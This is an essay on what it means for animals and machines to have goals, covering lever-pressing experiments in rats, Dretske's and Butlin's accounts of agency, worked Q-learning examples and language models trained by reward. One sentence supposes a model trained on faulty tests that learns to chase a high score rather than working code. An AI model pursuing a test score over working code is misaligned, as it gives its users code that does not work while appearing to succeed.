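Suppose we put the trained wanderer and the route-finder in a box with a lever. Pressing the lever brings a pellet half the time, and a pellet is worth 10 units to a hungry animal. The only alternative is grooming, which is worth 1. Each animal does whatever it values more.

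The wanderer stores a single number for the value of pressing. After each press, it moves this number a fifth of the way towards the value of what it just received. Half the presses bring a pellet worth 10 and half bring nothing, so with enough practice the number settles at around 5. The wanderer keeps no record of what pressing produces. The route-finder stores the chance that a press will bring a pellet, which is 0.5, and the pellet's present value, which is 10. When it has to choose, it multiplies them and also gets 5, so the two animals look the same during training.

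Now an illness reduces the pellet's value to 0. The route-finder multiplies 0.5 by 0, gets 0 and grooms instead. The wanderer's number for pressing is still 5, so it presses.

If no pellets come during the test, the wanderer's number falls to 4, then 3.2, and drops below 1 after the eighth press. The same happens to a wanderer that has gone off the free food instead, so comparing the two reveals no difference. A route-finder that has gone off the free food also starts by pressing, and it too stops after eight presses if each failure lowers its estimate of the chance of a pellet by a fifth.

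| Animal | Food it has gone off | Presses if no pellets come | Presses if pellets come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanderer | the lever food | 8 | 8 |
| Wanderer | the free food | 8 | keeps pressing |
| Route-finder | the lever food | 0 | 0 |
| Route-finder | the free food | 8 | keeps pressing |

The experimenters must withhold the food during the test. If pellets came, an animal that pressed the lever out of habit and had come to dislike the pellets would soon press less than one that still liked them, because pressing no longer produced food it liked. We could then mistake what it learned during the test for something it already knew.

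*Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* reports a case of this in real rats. When pressing brought no food, rats with an aversion to the pellets pressed as much as rats without one. They visited the place where the food arrived less often, so the aversion had worked. Once pressing brought pellets again, among the rats that had received salt water instead of a further drug, those with the aversion pressed less. The researchers attribute this to the nauseating food directly punishing the habit.

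### Dickinson's two criteria

Dickinson counts an action as goal-directed only if it meets two criteria. His goal criterion is that the action depends on whether its outcome is currently a goal for the animal. His instrumental criterion is that the action depends on the causal relationship between the action and the outcome.

Outcome devaluation tests the goal criterion, and it can be done without making the animal ill. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a version in which an animal learns to press a lever for food pellets and pull a chain for sugar solution, then has its fill of one of them just before the test. If it now favours the action that used to produce the other reward, it must have connected each action with its own result, because a general loss of appetite would have reduced both actions.

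To test the instrumental criterion, experimenters start giving the animal the same reward whether or not it acts, a procedure psychologists call contingency degradation. Rats then press less. The route-finder should stop pressing if it takes into account how much difference pressing makes. If the chance of a pellet is 0.5 either way, the difference is 0.5 minus 0.5, which is zero even when multiplied by 10.

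But the wanderer might also stop, because free pellets would sometimes arrive while it was grooming, which could raise its number for grooming from 1 to about 6. A better test uses two actions that earn different foods, and gives away only one of the foods. If the animal cuts back only on the action that used to earn that food, competition from grooming can't be the reason, because it would affect both actions.

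The notes from Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science match the parts of Dickinson's definition with ideas from other fields. Representing what an action causes corresponds roughly to a belief, or to a subjective probability in decision theory, and representing the outcome's value corresponds to a desire or preference. An animal that meets both criteria resembles Dennett's Popperian creatures, and one that has only habits resembles his Skinnerian creatures.

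Neither criterion mentions language or explicit self-knowledge. A rat needs information about pellets and levers to meet both criteria, but it does not need to believe that pellets are its goal. The criteria do not mention phenomenal consciousness either, although Dickinson and his colleague Bernard Balleine later argued that feeling helps animals learn what a reward is worth to them.

### How an action becomes a habit

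Several researchers tried to show the devaluation effect in rats before 1981, and all failed. Perez and Dickinson trace the failures to how the rats earned their food. The earlier experiments used an interval schedule, in which a pellet became available only after some time had passed, and the next press collected it. Feeding on nectar is similar, because a flower takes time to replace it. Adams and Dickinson used a ratio schedule, in which every press has the same chance of producing a pellet, however recently the last one came.

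In 1983 Dickinson and colleagues compared the schedules directly. In one comparison, they matched pairs of rats so that each press was equally likely to bring food on either schedule, and in another they matched how often pellets arrived. Both times, making the food unwanted reduced pressing only in the rats trained on the ratio schedule.

Perez and Dickinson think the explanation is how much pressing faster increases the rate of reward. On a ratio schedule, the rate of reward is Y = nB, where B is the rate of pressing and n is the chance that a press produces a reward. If n is one in ten, a rat that presses 10 times a minute gets one pellet a minute, and a rat that presses 20 times gets two. A common formula for an interval schedule is Y = B/(tB + a), where t is the interval and a depends on the conditions of the experiment. If t is one minute and a is 1, a rat that presses 10 times a minute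 gets about 0.91 pellets a minute, and a rat that presses 20 times gets about 0.95, which is only about 5 per cent more.

According to their theory, a rat keeps a short memory of how often it has recently pressed and how much food it has received. The more closely the two rise and fall together, the better it learns that pressing produces food. People seem to learn in a similar way. In a 2001 experiment by Phil Reed, volunteers pressed a space bar in a pretend investment task and judged pressing to be more effective on a ratio schedule, even when the probability or rate of payoff was the same.

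This theory could also explain why practice turns actions into habits. An experienced rat presses at a steady rate, so it rarely sees what happens when it doesn't press. Having a choice of levers should prevent this, since a rat that moves to another lever stops pressing the first one and stops getting food from it. In 2010 Kosaki and Dickinson trained rats on interval schedules with two levers, one for grain and one for sugar solution. Unlike rats with the same training on a single lever, these rats remained sensitive to devaluation, even when only one lever was present in the test.

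But the amount of practice does not by itself determine whether a habit forms. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, reports that rats can form a habit after about 360 rewarded presses if they work in long sessions. His laboratory then rewarded presses only while a 30-second tone was on. The rats pressed 30 to 40 times a minute during the tone and at most 10 times a minute without it. After 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses, they still pressed less when they no longer wanted the food. Rescorla and Colwill (1985), in *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training*, had also found that long practice does not always produce a habit.

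Bouton noticed that his rats received no food during about half of the tones. When he and his colleagues gave the rats at least one pellet during every tone, the rats did form a habit, although they made the same total number of rewarded presses as a comparison group that remained goal-directed. He suggests that animals stop paying attention to what they are doing once the reward becomes predictable. This result fits poorly with Perez and Dickinson's theory, because the rats pressed and got food mostly during the tone, so pressing and food were closely correlated.

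Predictability does not fully explain habit formation either. Rats formed habits when the signal to start was the lever sliding into the box, whether that signal led to food every time or only half the time. Bouton thinks this may be because the lever is easier to notice than a tone, but he says he and his colleagues do not fully understand the difference.

Bouton also reports that habits can be reversed. Moving a rat to a different place or giving it unexpected rewards can make its pressing depend on the food's value again. This suggests that a habit suppresses what the rat knows about the outcome without erasing it, whereas in Perez and Dickinson's model the habit replaces that knowledge. If he is right, a rat that fails the devaluation test may still have the information it needs to pass. Failing the test shows what controls the action in that situation, but it is poor evidence that the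 animal can't have goals in the narrow sense.

### Children and adults

In 2008 Ulrike Klossek and colleagues adapted the devaluation test for children aged about one and a half to four. The children touched pictures on a screen to play different cartoon clips. The researchers then showed them one clip repeatedly until they tired of it. When the pictures no longer played anything, the children over about two touched the picture for that clip less than the other picture. The youngest children did not favour either picture.

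In 2009, Ben Kenward and colleagues studied the question by making an outcome more valuable rather than less. Children learned to press a button to get an object out of a box, and the researchers then increased the object's value for some of them. After the object disappeared, two-year-olds in this group were more likely than other two-year-olds to press the button to try to get it back. The change made no such difference to children of 14 or 19 months.

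Rats also pass the test, so language can't be necessary for passing, even though children begin to pass at about the age when they start putting words together. Kenward and colleagues suggested several reasons why the younger children failed. The children might not have learned exactly what the button did, they might not have come to want the object more, or they might have done both but failed to put the two together when they had to choose.

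Training also affects how children do on the test. Klossek and colleagues later taught preschool children two actions, each of which played a different clip. After the children had tired of one clip, those who had learned by choosing between the actions picked the action that played the other clip. Those who had practised the actions separately picked both equally often, even though they had performed the actions as often as the first group. Children who are old enough to pass can therefore still fail, so it is risky to conclude from a failed test that a 19-month-old has no goals in the narrow sense.

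Kenward and colleagues also pointed out that psychologists use "goal-directed" for the control of movements towards a physical target. In that sense even newborns are goal-directed. The baby who pulls a blanket to reach the toy lying on it seems to be doing something more complicated. But to show that she is goal-directed in Dickinson's sense, we would need to know whether she would stop pulling if she lost interest in the toy.

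Adults usually pass the devaluation test, and researchers have had trouble getting them to fail it. In 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five attempts to create habits in people through long practice. Extra training did not make people less sensitive to the outcome's value in any of the five experiments. Two used tasks in which people had to avoid something unpleasant, and a third tested whether people would mistakenly respond for rewards that had lost their value. The last two were attempts to repeat the only published experiment that had shown the effect of extra training in people.

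The results mainly show that the test may miss habits in people who are paying attention. People do form habits, since most of us have driven a familiar route when we meant to go somewhere else. But people in a laboratory know they are in an experiment, and may think about a task they would do automatically at home. A few hours of practice is also very little compared with years of driving to work.

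A single response rate can also combine habitual and goal-directed responding. Reed's *Reinforcer devaluation affects within-bout responses to a greater degree than bout-initiation responses* reports six experiments in which people responded in bursts. Making the reward less valuable affected how much they responded within a burst more than how often they started one. The situation may trigger the start of a burst out of habit, while the reward's value helps determine how the burst continues.

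### Beliefs, desires and backward chicks

Cecilia Heyes and Dickinson argued in 1990 that an animal that meets both criteria acts on a belief about what its action will achieve and a desire for the result. Heyes had examined Dennett's arguments for describing animals in terms of beliefs and desires in *Contrasting Approaches to the Legitimation of Intentional Language within Comparative Psychology* (1987). According to Colin Allen, one of her complaints was that Dennett suggested too few experiments. The two criteria supply experiments whose results can count against a description in terms of belief and desire.

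Heyes and Dickinson thought this mattered because such descriptions are very hard to get rid of. People naturally apply them even to sunflowers turning towards the sun. They argued that if nobody can say when the description would be wrong, we have no reason to think it describes anything real.

The hardest test reverses the usual effect of an action. Wayne Hershberger put chicks in a runway with a food bowl that moved in the same direction as the chick but twice as fast, so walking towards the bowl drove it away and walking away brought it closer. The chicks kept walking towards the food. Heyes and Dickinson concluded that no belief about the effect of walking was guiding them.

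Allen and Marc Bekoff replied in 1995 that the chicks still got food about 30 per cent of the time, which might be enough to keep them believing that approaching food is the way to get it. People also keep using methods that work less than a third of the time.

Heyes and Dickinson answered with data from a pigeon. The bird had learned that a small visual signal meant food was coming, so it pecked at the signal. The experimenters then cancelled the food whenever the bird pecked. Because food no longer followed the signal, the pigeon eventually stopped pecking. Food then followed the signal again, and the pigeon went back to pecking. This cycle occurred twice in 40 trials, and Heyes and Dickinson said that such cycles often continue indefinitely.

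A low rate of success can't explain this pattern, because getting food by not pecking made the pigeon peck again. If it had believed that holding back brought food, it would have held back. The law of effect doesn't explain the pattern either, since pecking never produced food during these trials. The pigeon seems to have learned only that food followed the signal, as Pavlov's dogs did with the bell, and pigeons peck at things that signal food. Its behaviour shows that an animal may expect an outcome, and care about it, without acting to bring it about.

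The chicks and the pigeon did badly only in situations their ancestors would never have met, but those are the situations that can distinguish knowledge from a well-adapted instinct.

Allen and Bekoff's other examples included the "search image" that helps a predator spot prey and the "cognitive map" that a bee may use to find its way. These might be genuine representations even if they fail the tests. Heyes and Dickinson accepted that a mental state can cause responses that do nothing to achieve its object. For example, the thought of an exam can make someone sweat, although sweating does not help them pass. But they asked how anyone could tell from such a response that a state with content had caused it. The question is fair for sweating but less persuasive for a bee that uses a map to take a new short cut, because the short cut makes sense only if the map is roughly right.

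Okasha also doubts the instrumental criterion, because he thinks an animal could act on states like beliefs and desires without reasoning about what each action would achieve. His own standard is behaviour too flexible to explain without such states.

Some behaviour in the wild seems to meet that standard. Carolyn Ristau studied plovers, which use the broken-wing trick that Dennett discussed. The plovers adjust the display to the predator's position and movements, and she concluded that they want to lead it away. Scrub jays may wait to hide food until a watching bird has gone. Nicola Clayton, Nathan Emery and Dickinson himself argued that the jays have beliefs and desires about the food they hide.

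But this standard can easily mislead us, as Okasha's example of Portia spiders shows. These spiders hunt other spiders and will take a detour that hides their prey from view. Experiments have shown that they follow a simple rule, turning according to whether they can see horizontal lines. Before those experiments, an observer could reasonably have thought that only planning would explain the detour, because the spiders seem to scan the ground and plan a route before setting off.

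The same problem affects studies of planning in apes and ravens. *What can associative learning do for planning?* presents a computer model that learns by attaching values to situations and to actions that lead to them. The model reproduced the main patterns from one study of orangutans and bonobos and one of ravens. A simpler explanation than planning was therefore available, though this doesn't show that the animals learned in the same way as the model.

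For this reason, Dickinson's criteria are the better test, even if Okasha is right that they would make a poor definition. They may overlook some animals that have goals in the narrow sense, but they specify in advance what behaviour counts as failing. Okasha's standard, by contrast, depends on whether anyone has thought of a simpler explanation yet. He accepts that it is vague and doubts that a fully explicit test is possible, because representations affect behaviour too indirectly.

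It is less clear that passing the devaluation test establishes belief and desire. The route-finder in the example passed with two stored numbers and a multiplication. In reinforcement learning, the branch of computing that studies learning from reward, "model-based" programs can do the same, using a model of what each action leads to and how valuable the results are. Someone who thinks, as Davidson did, that beliefs require more than this can accept all the experimental results and say that they show something simpler than belief. But the route-finder still has a goal in the narrow sense.

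### McFarland's doubts

David McFarland, the Oxford researcher on animal behaviour who debated goals with Montefiore, distinguished three kinds of system. A goal-achieving system recognises its goal when it reaches it, or at least changes its behaviour at that point, but its surroundings largely determine how it gets there. A goal-seeking system tends towards a goal without representing it, as a marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl. A goal-directed system contains an explicit representation of the goal, which helps to direct its behaviour.

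The untrained wanderer is a goal-achieving system. It changes what it does when it finds food, but chance and the layout of the pen determine when that happens. Training by the law of effect can make it find food faster, but it is still only goal-achieving, because a stronger response to the pen is not a representation of food. The route-finder is goal-directed. McFarland would not have credited the marble with a purpose just because it is goal-seeking, so his scheme avoids Nagel's problem with marbles.

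McFarland then argued in 1989 that even human behaviour never reaches the highest grade. According to Okasha, he held that natural selection has programmed us with the delusion that we and other people act for the sake of goals. He seems to have thought this because he could not see how to reconcile beliefs and desires with what neuroscience finds in the brain, and so did not believe in mental representations at all. Montefiore and Noble found his position rather extreme but suspected that many working scientists took something like it for granted.

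The experiments on rats count against McFarland's view. Adams and Dickinson gave two groups the same training and the same kind of illness, but paired the illness with a different food in each group. Something in each rat must have carried the information that pressing produced, for example, sugar rather than grain, or the groups would have pressed equally. Most scientists would call a brain state a representation if it stands for a particular food, can be wrong about what pressing brings, and helps to control the pressing. McFarland could have replied that this was a physical state with no mental content, but it would still fit that definition. A representation doesn't have to be conscious, or recognizable as a belief when someone examines the brain.

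Denis Noble answered McFarland differently. He agreed that intentions do not cause events in nerves, but thought it correct to say that intentionality is responsible for what people do. Noble's 2022 article on Wilkes traces the argument to a 1967 exchange with the philosopher Charles Taylor. Noble had objected that every difference in behaviour must correspond to a difference in the nerves. Taylor agreed, but pointed out that the behaviour might show an explanatory pattern that the nerve events lacked. This resembles Dennett's later example of the many different finger movements that would place the same order for shares.

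Noble illustrates the point with the squid, which escapes predators by shooting out a jet of water. An unusually thick nerve fibre carries the signal quickly. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley won a Nobel Prize for work that included equations describing how the signal travels along the fibre. The zoologist J. Z. Young, who had discovered the fibre, joked that this was like giving the prize to the typewriter instead of the author. The equations describe how the signal moves, but an explanation of why squid have such a thick fibre has to mention escape.

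The example supports explanations in terms of purpose, but it does little to refute McFarland's claim. A squid could have a fibre that evolved for escape and still contain no representation of escaping, so McFarland could accept everything Noble says about the fibre and still deny that the squid is goal-directed.

Kathy Wilkes, who sided with McFarland on many points, thought the conflict between intentions and neuroscience was mostly an illusion. She argued that causing something, explaining it and being responsible for it are different, and that what counts as an explanation depends on what puzzles the person asking. If someone asks why a man crossed the road, "to post a letter" is usually a good answer, but a physiologist who wants to know how his legs moved needs an answer about nerves and muscles. Wilkes found it increasingly hard to think of real cases in which two such answers were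 rival explanations of exactly the same thing.

Wilkes was probably right about the man and his letter, and her argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks that describing the nerves makes the letter irrelevant. But it does not cover every explanation that mentions a goal. "The rat pressed because it wanted the food" does more than satisfy someone's curiosity, because it competes with "the rat pressed out of habit". If the rat keeps pressing at the same rate after it has stopped wanting the food, the first explanation is wrong.

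## Learning as the source of goals, from 1988

Even a rat that presses a lever out of habit does so partly because pressing has brought it food. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), the American philosopher Fred Dretske built a theory of action on explanations of this kind. He argued that learning can make an inner state control behaviour because of what that state indicates, and that this makes the behaviour a purposeful action.

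### Dretske's three conditions

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains the theory with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Whenever a red pellet is in view, the bird's visual system goes into a particular state. At first this state has no special link to eating. But the bird pecks at various things as it explores, the red pellets taste good, and it gradually comes to peck whenever it is in that state. On Dretske's theory, the pecking is an action because it meets three conditions:

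1. An inner state of the system is correlated with some feature of its surroundings.
2. The system learns to produce the behaviour when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because of the correlation.

If the state had occurred at random, pecking while in it would have brought no more pellets than pecking at any other time, and the bird would not have learned to peck in that state. So what the state indicates helps explain why it now causes pecking. Dretske concluded that the state represents red pellets, and he was willing to call it a thought or a belief. If a red bead later puts the bird into the same state, the bird is mistaken. On Dretske's theory, unlike Davidson's, the bird can be mistaken without language or any idea of what a mistake is.

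A thermostat has an inner state that correlates with low temperature and turns on the heating. The scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, must have some inner state that correlates with the season. Dretske denied that thought governs what either of them does, because neither learned anything. A designer connected the thermostat's parts, and natural selection gave the plant its timing.

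### Why learning?

Butlin reports that Dennett (1991) objected in *Ways of Establishing Harmony* that it is unclear why the connection has to come from learning. Evolution or a designer can also link an inner state to a behaviour because of what the state indicates.

An earlier example in Dennett's *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988) shows how selection might do this. An American drinks machine goes into a certain state when someone inserts a quarter, and then accepts the coin. If a worthless metal disc produces the same state, we say the machine has made a mistake. Someone then ships the machine to Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same size, weight and metal as an American quarter. Dennett says that if the local drinks company chose the machine because it can detect quarter-balboas, then detecting them is what the state is now for. Accepting an American quarter would now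 be the mistake, even though the machine has learned nothing and its insides haven't changed.

Dretske could agree about the machine, on the grounds that its states have meaning only through the people who use it. He thought even the most sophisticated computers of the 1980s lacked something essential to rational agents. Dennett thought the same rules of interpretation apply to people, and that no deeper fact determines what our own states mean.

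Dretske had a general reply to theories that depend on interpretation. Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi's *Robot Intentionality III* quotes him comparing a theory of the mind to a recipe. A recipe that lists candy as an ingredient can't explain what candy is, and a recipe for thought can't include interpretations or explanatory stances, because those are already thoughts. This is a good reason to look for something in the bird itself. But natural selection doesn't interpret anything either, so the reply doesn't explain why learning should count as a source of goals and evolution should not.

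One reason for the learning condition is that an agent's behaviour should depend on what it has found out for itself and not only on what its designer knew. The bird eats red pellets because of what happened when it ate them before, whereas a plant's disposition to change colour in summer did not come from anything in its own life. However, the bird could learn to eat red pellets only because it had evolved to like how they taste, so the difference seems to be one of degree. A weaker reason for the condition is that without it, thermostats and plants would be agents. Butlin finds this reason unsatisfying, and it would not trouble Dennett, who already counted thermostats as intentional systems, though uninteresting ones.

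Dennett expected to find only such differences. In *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality* (1993), he accepted that evolution, learning or both could give an organism or artefact mechanisms that tend to produce appropriate behaviour in new circumstances. He denied that any system, human or otherwise, tracks meanings perfectly. Some engineers are so set in their ways that they find a good design only if they happen to think of it, much as evolution can keep a useful mutation only if one happens to occur.

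In 1993 Dretske argued from his theory that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because intelligence has to come from learning and anything artificial comes from a designer. Butlin points out that Dretske's own book had mentioned artificial networks that learn. For such systems, Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet.

### A classifier that pursues nothing

AlexNet, a network from 2012, sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. During training, it gives each category a probability for each photograph, and the training procedure adjusts the network's connections to make the correct label more likely. After enough photographs, pandas produce a distinctive pattern of activity in the network, and this pattern causes the output "panda". Training preserved this link between pattern and output because the pattern is correlated with pandas, so AlexNet meets all three of Dretske's conditions.

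But it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything. Butlin compares it to a heart, which has a function and can perform it well or badly, but has no goals. *Content, intention, and explanation* argues, in a related criticism of Dretske, that even if his theory explains single behaviours, it has trouble with sequences in which each step contributes to a goal.

Butlin's solution is to add a condition about what the system learns from. AlexNet's answers don't affect which photograph comes next, so AlexNet can't learn to give an answer for the sake of what that answer makes possible. Butlin proposes that something is an agent, and has goals, only if it responds selectively to its inputs as a result of a process that includes learning. This process must also use information about how the system's outputs affect its later inputs, and must serve to increase a particular kind of feedback, such as reward,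 over a whole series of interactions.

### How credit reaches an early move

Reinforcement learning meets both conditions. AlexNet's training gave it the right answer after every attempt, but a reinforcement learner gets only a number, called a reward, and an observation of the resulting situation after each action. It has to work out which actions bring the most reward in the long run.

Suppose an animal stands at a closed gate with a crumb beside it. Eating the crumb gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. Pushing the gate leads to a ramp, and climbing the ramp leads to a dish of food worth 10, but neither step brings a reward itself. An animal that learned only from the next reward would always eat the crumb.

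A method called Q-learning avoids this. It stores an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that will follow from taking action a in situation s. After each action it calculates an error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward the action has just brought, and Q(s′, a′) is the current estimate for the best action in the new situation. The discount γ (gamma), usually between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Adding R to the discounted estimate gives an improved estimate of what the action was worth, and subtracting the old estimate from this gives the error. The learner then adjusts the old estimate to reduce the error, usually correcting only part of it at a time. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example assumes that the learner corrects the whole error, that γ is 0.9 and that every estimate starts at 0.

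While exploring, the animal happens to go through the gate and up to the dish three times. On the first run, pushing the gate and climbing the ramp bring no reward and lead to situations where every estimate is still 0, so the errors for both actions are 0. The error for eating is 10 + 0 − 0, which is 10. On the second run, climbing leads to the dish, where the animal now values eating at 10, so the error for climbing is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0, which is 9. On the third run, pushing the gate leads to the ramp, where the animal now values climbing at 9, so the error for pushing is 0 + 0.9 × 9 − 0, which is 8.1.

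| Estimates | Push the gate | Climb the ramp | Eat from the dish |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After run 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| After run 2 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| After run 3 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

Pushing the gate has never brought an immediate reward, but the animal now values it far more than the crumb. It pushes the gate because of what this makes possible later, which is what Butlin requires. In 2015, researchers combined Q-learning with a neural network that learned to play Atari video games at a human level from the screen pixels and the score. In these games too, a move that doesn't change the score may be necessary for a high score later.

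The wanderer at the lever was simpler: it compared one number for pressing with another for grooming, and neither action changed the situation it faced next. Butlin says programs for such problems are not generally agents, so on his account the wanderer probably had no goal, even though it learned from reward.

### One property or two?

Suppose the animal falls ill after eating the same food somewhere else, so that the food becomes worth 0, and we put it back at the gate. It still values pushing at 8.1 and the crumb at no more than 1, so it pushes the gate. Its estimate for eating falls to 0 on the first run, for climbing on the second and for pushing on the third, so it goes through the gate three times for food it doesn't want before it settles for the crumb. The animal has a goal by Butlin's test but fails the outcome devaluation test.

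Conversely, a robot could pass the devaluation test without having learned anything about its pen, if its programmer gave it an accurate map of the pen and a sensor that reads the food's current value. It would use these to work out the best route, and if the food spoiled, it would stay where it was. Butlin denies that systems like this are agents, because they rely on a model that the programmer supplied and so have little autonomy.

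Researchers who follow Dickinson can point out that nothing in the Q-learning animal represents what the gate leads to. Its estimate for pushing would be the same 8.1 if the dish had held water worth 10, so the animal can't use that number to stop pushing when it stops wanting food but still wants water. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) sets a similar standard by defining an agent as something that can model the outcomes of its possible actions, and the Q-learning animal has no such model.

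Butlin can reply that looking only at what happens just before an action misses an important difference. Neither AlexNet nor the Atari program does much reasoning before it responds, but only the Atari program has learned to act in ways that lead to later successes. We have to mention the later score to explain why it makes a particular move.

Both sides are right about their own examples, but they are describing different properties. A system can do something because doing it has led to an outcome in the past, or because the system currently represents that outcome and its value. The Q-learning animal has only the first property, and the robot has only the second. Butlin says his account isn't meant to describe having a goal in mind, or the difference between goal-directed and habitual behaviour.

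Copies raise a separate difficulty for the historical property. Suppose we train a second program to imitate the Q-learning animal by showing it the right move in each situation. The imitator pushes the gate, climbs the ramp and eats, but Butlin says it has no goals, because its own training took no account of what each move leads to. Dennett would presumably ascribe the same goals to both. Now suppose an engineer copies the original's finished estimates onto another machine. Butlin accepts that a system can still be an agent after it has stopped learning, so he should probably accept the copy as an agent too. He would then need to explain why copying preserves a goal if imitation doesn't. He could answer that the copy keeps the estimates themselves, while the imitator reproduces only the choices they led to. But that answer distinguishes the two programs by what they now contain, and his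 test was supposed to depend on how they came about.

### Degrees of agency

Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, rates a system on five separate scales: how far it pursues goals, acts without prompting, affects the world without help, plans ahead and acts for reasons. He therefore doesn't have to choose a single test. He understands minimal goals as Dennett does, so even bacteria have them. A higher level of goal-directedness requires the kind of control that outcome devaluation experiments test for. He classes Butlin's learned sensitivity to later rewards as planning rather than goal-directedness. The gate-pushing animal would therefore score low on goal-directedness but have at least a minimal ability to plan.

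In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) went further than in his earlier article. He argued that reinforcement learners are agents in a minimal sense, and that those that use a model of their surroundings to search ahead may reasonably count as acting for reasons. Dung thinks that searching ahead shows only goal-directed control, and that acting for reasons may also require a system to represent its reasons as reasons and be able to reject them. This would require a form of self-knowledge, but only for the most demanding kind of agency. Dung's scales do not presuppose phenomenal consciousness, and he leaves open whether anything could score highly on all of them without it.

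Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) set a higher standard for having goals. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, they argue that current AI systems lack genuine agency because they work within the rigid limits of objectives that people have programmed. This argument seems to rule out rats too, since they didn't choose to value food. It would be stronger if it were about how far a system can acquire new preferences. Dung counts cats as highly autonomous partly because they acquire new preferences during their lives.

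The psychologist Michael Tomasello starts from control instead of learning. His *Agency and Intentionality* (2025) describes some organisms as feedback control systems that pursue goals, decide how best to pursue them in the current situation and monitor whether their behaviour is working. In *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents* (2025), he suggests that AI researchers could learn from how such agents evolved. Humans' ancestors had increasingly complex forms of agency, and humans then added shared agency, coordinated through language.

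If agency begins with feedback control, a simple self-correcting device such as a thermostat could be closer to being an agent than a fluent language model is. A thermostat turns on the heat, measures the temperature and keeps heating if the room is still cold, while a program that only continues a text does not check whether its words have achieved anything. But the thermostat makes no informed decision about how to warm the room, so it has only part of what Tomasello describes. A language model also has a feedback loop when it runs code, reads the error message and tries something else.

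### Language models trained by reward

Butlin concludes that a language model is not an agent while it is learning to predict the next word of existing text, because its predictions have no effect on what comes next. It resembles the program that imitates the gate-pushing animal. The people who wrote the text often chose words for their effect, but training rewards the model only for matching those words. Dung, by contrast, credits sufficiently complex language models with the minimal goal of predicting text accurately, because treating them as having that goal is the best way to predict what they do.

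Developers often train such models further with rewards. InstructGPT, for example, began as the language model GPT-3, and its developers used reinforcement learning to make it give answers that human users judged better. Butlin doesn't say whether this made InstructGPT an agent. He says that for it to be one, its outputs must have affected its later inputs during training, and it must have some way to evaluate whole sequences of outputs.

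If each word is a separate output, InstructGPT seems to qualify. Every word it writes becomes part of the input for the next, and a reward for the finished answer can strengthen an opening word that made a good ending possible. But we could also treat the whole answer as one output. The model then receives a question, answers it and gets a reward, and its answer doesn't affect the next question, which makes it more like the wanderer at the lever. Butlin takes this view of translation programs that compare several complete sentences before choosing one, saying that their outputs are whole sentences, which they don't select for their effects on later inputs. The result of his test is therefore unclear until we decide what counts as a single output.

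A model that is rewarded for completing a long task meets the test more clearly. If it writes a program, runs it and fixes the errors, each step changes what it sees next, however we divide up its behaviour. Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, regards reinforcement learning as the basis for agency in artificial systems. But the forum post *Think carefully before calling RL policies "agents"* does not regard reinforcement learning as strong evidence that training produces agents, though it acknowledges that in many methods a system's current behaviour affects its future training.

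Even if such a model has a goal, we may not be able to tell which one from its history. Working code and a high score may have gone together throughout its training, so either could explain what it learned to do. A faulty test that gave a high score to code that didn't work would separate the two.

A language model might also come to pursue something without training by reward. Sorbonne Université's *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* describes language agents, which are language models inside software that gives them a memory, a way to act and often a stored list of goals. Suppose "book a flight" is on an agent's list, and its model has never been trained by reward. The agent fails Butlin's test, at least if nothing else in it learns from results. But if it stops looking for flights as soon as the item is deleted, a representation of the outcome may be guiding what it does.

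We could test this by letting the system come across an email saying that the meeting in the other city is off, with no mention of stopping, and seeing whether it works out for itself that the flight has become pointless. This would be a better test than telling it halfway through the task that nobody needs the flight any more. If it stopped after being told that, it would be weak evidence of a goal in the narrow sense, because developers train many models to follow instructions, and the message might simply trigger a learned response.

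## Consciousness as a condition, from 1990

In *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science*, the American philosopher John Searle (1990) argued that no state is really a desire, an intention or a belief unless it could in principle become conscious. He called this the connection principle. By consciousness he meant phenomenal consciousness, not awareness. He would have said that even a program that worked out for itself that a flight had become pointless only behaved as if it had a goal.

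### Wanting water but not H2O

Searle's argument depends on what he called aspectual shape. People think about things, and want things, in some ways and not in others. A man may want a glass of water without wanting a glass of H2O, perhaps because he has never heard of hydrogen. Countless descriptions are true of what is in the glass, but he wants it only under some of them. Searle, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), gave the argument in seven steps, which run roughly as follows:

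1. Some things really have aims and beliefs, and others only behave as if they had them. Only the real ones are mental.
2. Unconscious beliefs and desires can be real. A man in a dreamless sleep really does believe that Denver is the capital of Colorado.
3. Every real mental state, conscious or not, presents its object under some aspect.
4. Facts about behaviour or the brain, described in their own terms, do not fix that aspect.
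5. While a mental state is unconscious, nothing exists of it except facts about the brain.
6. It can therefore have an aspect only because it is a possible conscious thought or experience.
7. So an unconscious mental state is a feature of the brain that can cause conscious thoughts with that aspect.

The fourth step is the most controversial. Whatever the man does to get water, he also does to get H2O. Searle thought that asking him which he wants would not settle the matter, because we would still have to know what he meant by the words. We could find out with a perfect brain scanner only if we already knew which patterns of nerve activity go with which desires. Searle insisted that no amount of behaviour or nerve activity, described as such, makes it true that the man wants the stuff as water, so the problem is not just one of evidence.

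Searle compared an unconscious desire to a poison, which is poisonous in the bottle because of what it would do to someone who drank it. His example of an unconscious goal is a man told by a hypnotist to crawl around on the floor after waking. The man crawls, and says he may have lost his watch there. Searle accepted that the man really intends to obey the hypnotist, because something in the man's brain is capable of producing a conscious thought of doing so, even if repression or brain damage prevents it.

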